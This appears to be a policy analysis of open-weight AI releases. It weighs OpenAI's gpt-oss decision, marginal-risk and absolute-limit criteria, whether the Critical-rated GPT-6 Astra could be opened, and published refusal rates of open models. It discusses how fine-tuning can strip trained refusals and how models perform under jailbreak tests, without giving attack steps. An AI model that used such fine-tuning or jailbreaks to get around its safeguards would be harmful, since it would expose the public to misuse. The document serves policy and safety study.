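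Training a model to resist all further changes would also defeat the reason for releasing its weights. Developers want to teach the model Greek, or their company's products, and OpenAI published a guide to help them. Blocking only harmful changes would require a way to distinguish them from useful ones, and Wallace and colleagues note that fine-tuning for ordinary science or security work can produce dangerous skills as a by-product. If a vaccine laboratory can improve the model's virology, no defence can keep that virology from anyone who downloads the laboratory's version.

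### Should OpenAI have released the weights at all?

If post-training cannot stop a determined attacker, the most effective safeguard is not to release the weights. OpenAI defended releasing gpt-oss on the basis of marginal risk, arguing that attackers could already get similar help from other open models, so withholding this one would have prevented little harm.

The usual objection is that this reasoning can be repeated. Suppose every company considers a four-point lead on some hazard test too small to matter. After five such releases, open models score 20 points higher, and each company can truthfully say it added almost nothing. Mowshowitz describes gpt-oss as better than its rivals, but not by enough to justify withholding it, and says this process "can then repeat".

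An absolute limit would stop the process at some point, and OpenAI also applied one, requiring the fine-tuned model to stay below High capability. Mowshowitz thinks this combination is the right rule for anyone who insists on releasing weights, provided that a different test result would have stopped the release. Mowshowitz also concedes much of the marginal argument. If other companies will publish whatever they build regardless of OpenAI, its small step does not cause theirs. A stricter rule, under which no release may exceed the existing open models, would work only if the whole industry followed it. No such industry-wide rule exists, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

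Mowshowitz's central argument against gpt-oss is that one release makes the next one stronger. The models reason well for their size and show their full chains of thought, so anyone can use them to generate cheap, high-quality training data or build on them directly. Mowshowitz expected Chinese companies to do both, narrow the gap with American ones, and then be cited as proof that export controls had failed. Even setting aside the risk of direct misuse, Mowshowitz called the release "a huge mistake". OpenAI had deliberately avoided training the chain of thought directly, and another worry was that others would do so to raise gpt-oss's benchmark scores.

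There are decent replies. Rivals could already learn from R1's reasoning, and DeepSeek had little need to learn from OpenAI. Mowshowitz also offers the counterargument that nobody will want to use the models if they aren't good enough. Nvidia did find one good enough to use as a teacher, but Nvidia is American, so this isn't a case of the models helping a foreign rival.

In August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. The forecast of Chinese success was right, but it is unclear whether gpt-oss contributed, because Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek were already improving quickly before it came out. Mowshowitz's account would be supported by evidence that a leading Chinese model had learned from gpt-oss's reasoning, or that Chinese models improved suddenly in the months after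 the release, but popularity on one service doesn't show either.

Other safety researchers were less critical of the decision. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests. Greenblatt saw about a 25% chance that people would later judge gpt-oss-120b to have been at the High level, but thought that releasing it made the world safer on balance. That is a high chance of having crossed the company's own threshold when the release can't be undone, so his view only makes sense if the benefits are large or the added danger is small. David Manheim, who generally opposes opening frontier models, thought gpt-oss was unlikely to help a bioterrorist more than what was already available without monitoring. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, praised the company for fine-tuning the model and disclosing which outside recommendations it had rejected.

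The benefits of open weights are easier to point to than the harms. Sam Altman argued at the launch that people should be able to control and modify their own AI, and mentioned privacy. Casper and colleagues add that open weights keep power from concentrating in a few companies and let outsiders do safety research on capable models. Ri and colleagues did such research on gpt-oss. They could predict its refusals only because they could read its internal state, which no outsider can do with o3. These benefits do not offset a catastrophic risk, but they are a good reason not to demand that a release add no risk.

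### Could OpenAI open a model like Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI gave a model, GPT-6 Astra, its first Critical rating, the level above High in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On a set of 20 recent, serious flaws in a browser component, Astra found and used two further unreported flaws. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September.

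OpenAI judged that release acceptable because of several layers of protection. It trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, added classifiers to detect abuse, monitored the model's reasoning and actions, and restricted the most advanced uses. Only the trained behaviour would come with downloaded weights. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but Astra still failed to refuse about one request in 12, even with its weights unmodified.

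OpenAI doesn't discuss open weights in its account of Astra, so its plans can only be inferred. The standard it used for gpt-oss would clearly rule out releasing the weights of Astra or of the GPT-5.6 models, which it treats as High. If OpenAI keeps to that standard, any new open model has to stay below a fixed capability limit while its closed models move further above it.

Other companies may not keep their open models below the same ceiling. Mozilla puts the average lag of open models behind closed ones at about four months, while Casper and colleagues cite estimates of six to 12. OpenAI deployed its first model with High cybersecurity capability in February 2026. If the four-month lag held for hacking, open models reached that level around June and will reach Astra's in early 2027. The lag estimates are averages over general tests, so the real dates could be quite different. Amazon reports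 that Astra scored 67.9 on a set of scientific computing tasks and the best open model scored 35.7, a gap that seems unlikely to close in a month or two.

Once open models pass the ceiling, OpenAI's two criteria will conflict. Marginal risk would permit a release, because attackers would already have something as good, but the absolute limit would forbid it. Until then, waiting has some value because it gives defenders time to patch flaws before attackers get an equal tool. OpenAI was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers and planned to widen defenders' access to Astra. This extra time is a reason to favor the absolute limit, at least while OpenAI is ahead. The argument is weaker for a company in OpenAI's position in August 2025, when its open model was only slightly better than the ones people already had.

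### What other developers publish

A written policy is one sign of how a developer approaches such decisions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published one by December 2025. The list included OpenAI, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, but not Mistral or any Chinese developer. Z.AI, which is Chinese, has since helped write a framework for open-weight releases.

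Amazon's policy covers the hazards in general terms. It defines Critical Capability Thresholds, such as the ability to guide someone in developing and deploying weapons of mass destruction, and promises "appropriate safeguards" if one of Amazon's frontier models crosses them. For a hosted model, that could mean filters or restricted access. Neither would work on other people's copies of Ergo, which Amazon released with open weights in December 2026. The only dependable safeguards would be ones Amazon applied before release, including a decision not to release the model. Amazon's announcement of Ergo presents open weights chiefly as a way to give customers control, and supports the model with results on coding, science and office work, which don't measure what an attacker could make of it.

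For the Chinese models, much of the comparable evidence comes from competitors and vendors. Ubicloud says independent safety studies of open-weight models "barely exist". Mistral measured how often several models refuse malicious cyber requests, using prompts from three public benchmarks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%, Z.AI's GLM-5.3 87% and Moonshot's Kimi K3 94%. Refusal rates thus vary widely among Chinese developers, and Kimi K3 refused more than Google's open Gemma-4-31B, which refused 84%.

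Mistral Large 4 came first in that comparison, with a refusal rate of 96.6%. Mistral presents this as evidence that the model can tell attack from defence, and the model also scores highly on defensive tasks, which is an attractive combination. But that rate was measured on the model as Mistral shipped it, and Mistral also advertises that customers can adapt it and run security work under their own policies. The same model solved 93% of the 40 exercises in Cybench, which are drawn from security competitions. Those skills would remain available to someone who had trained the refusals away. OpenAI's fine-tuning study of gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' later study of Inkling address that case directly, which no refusal rate can do.
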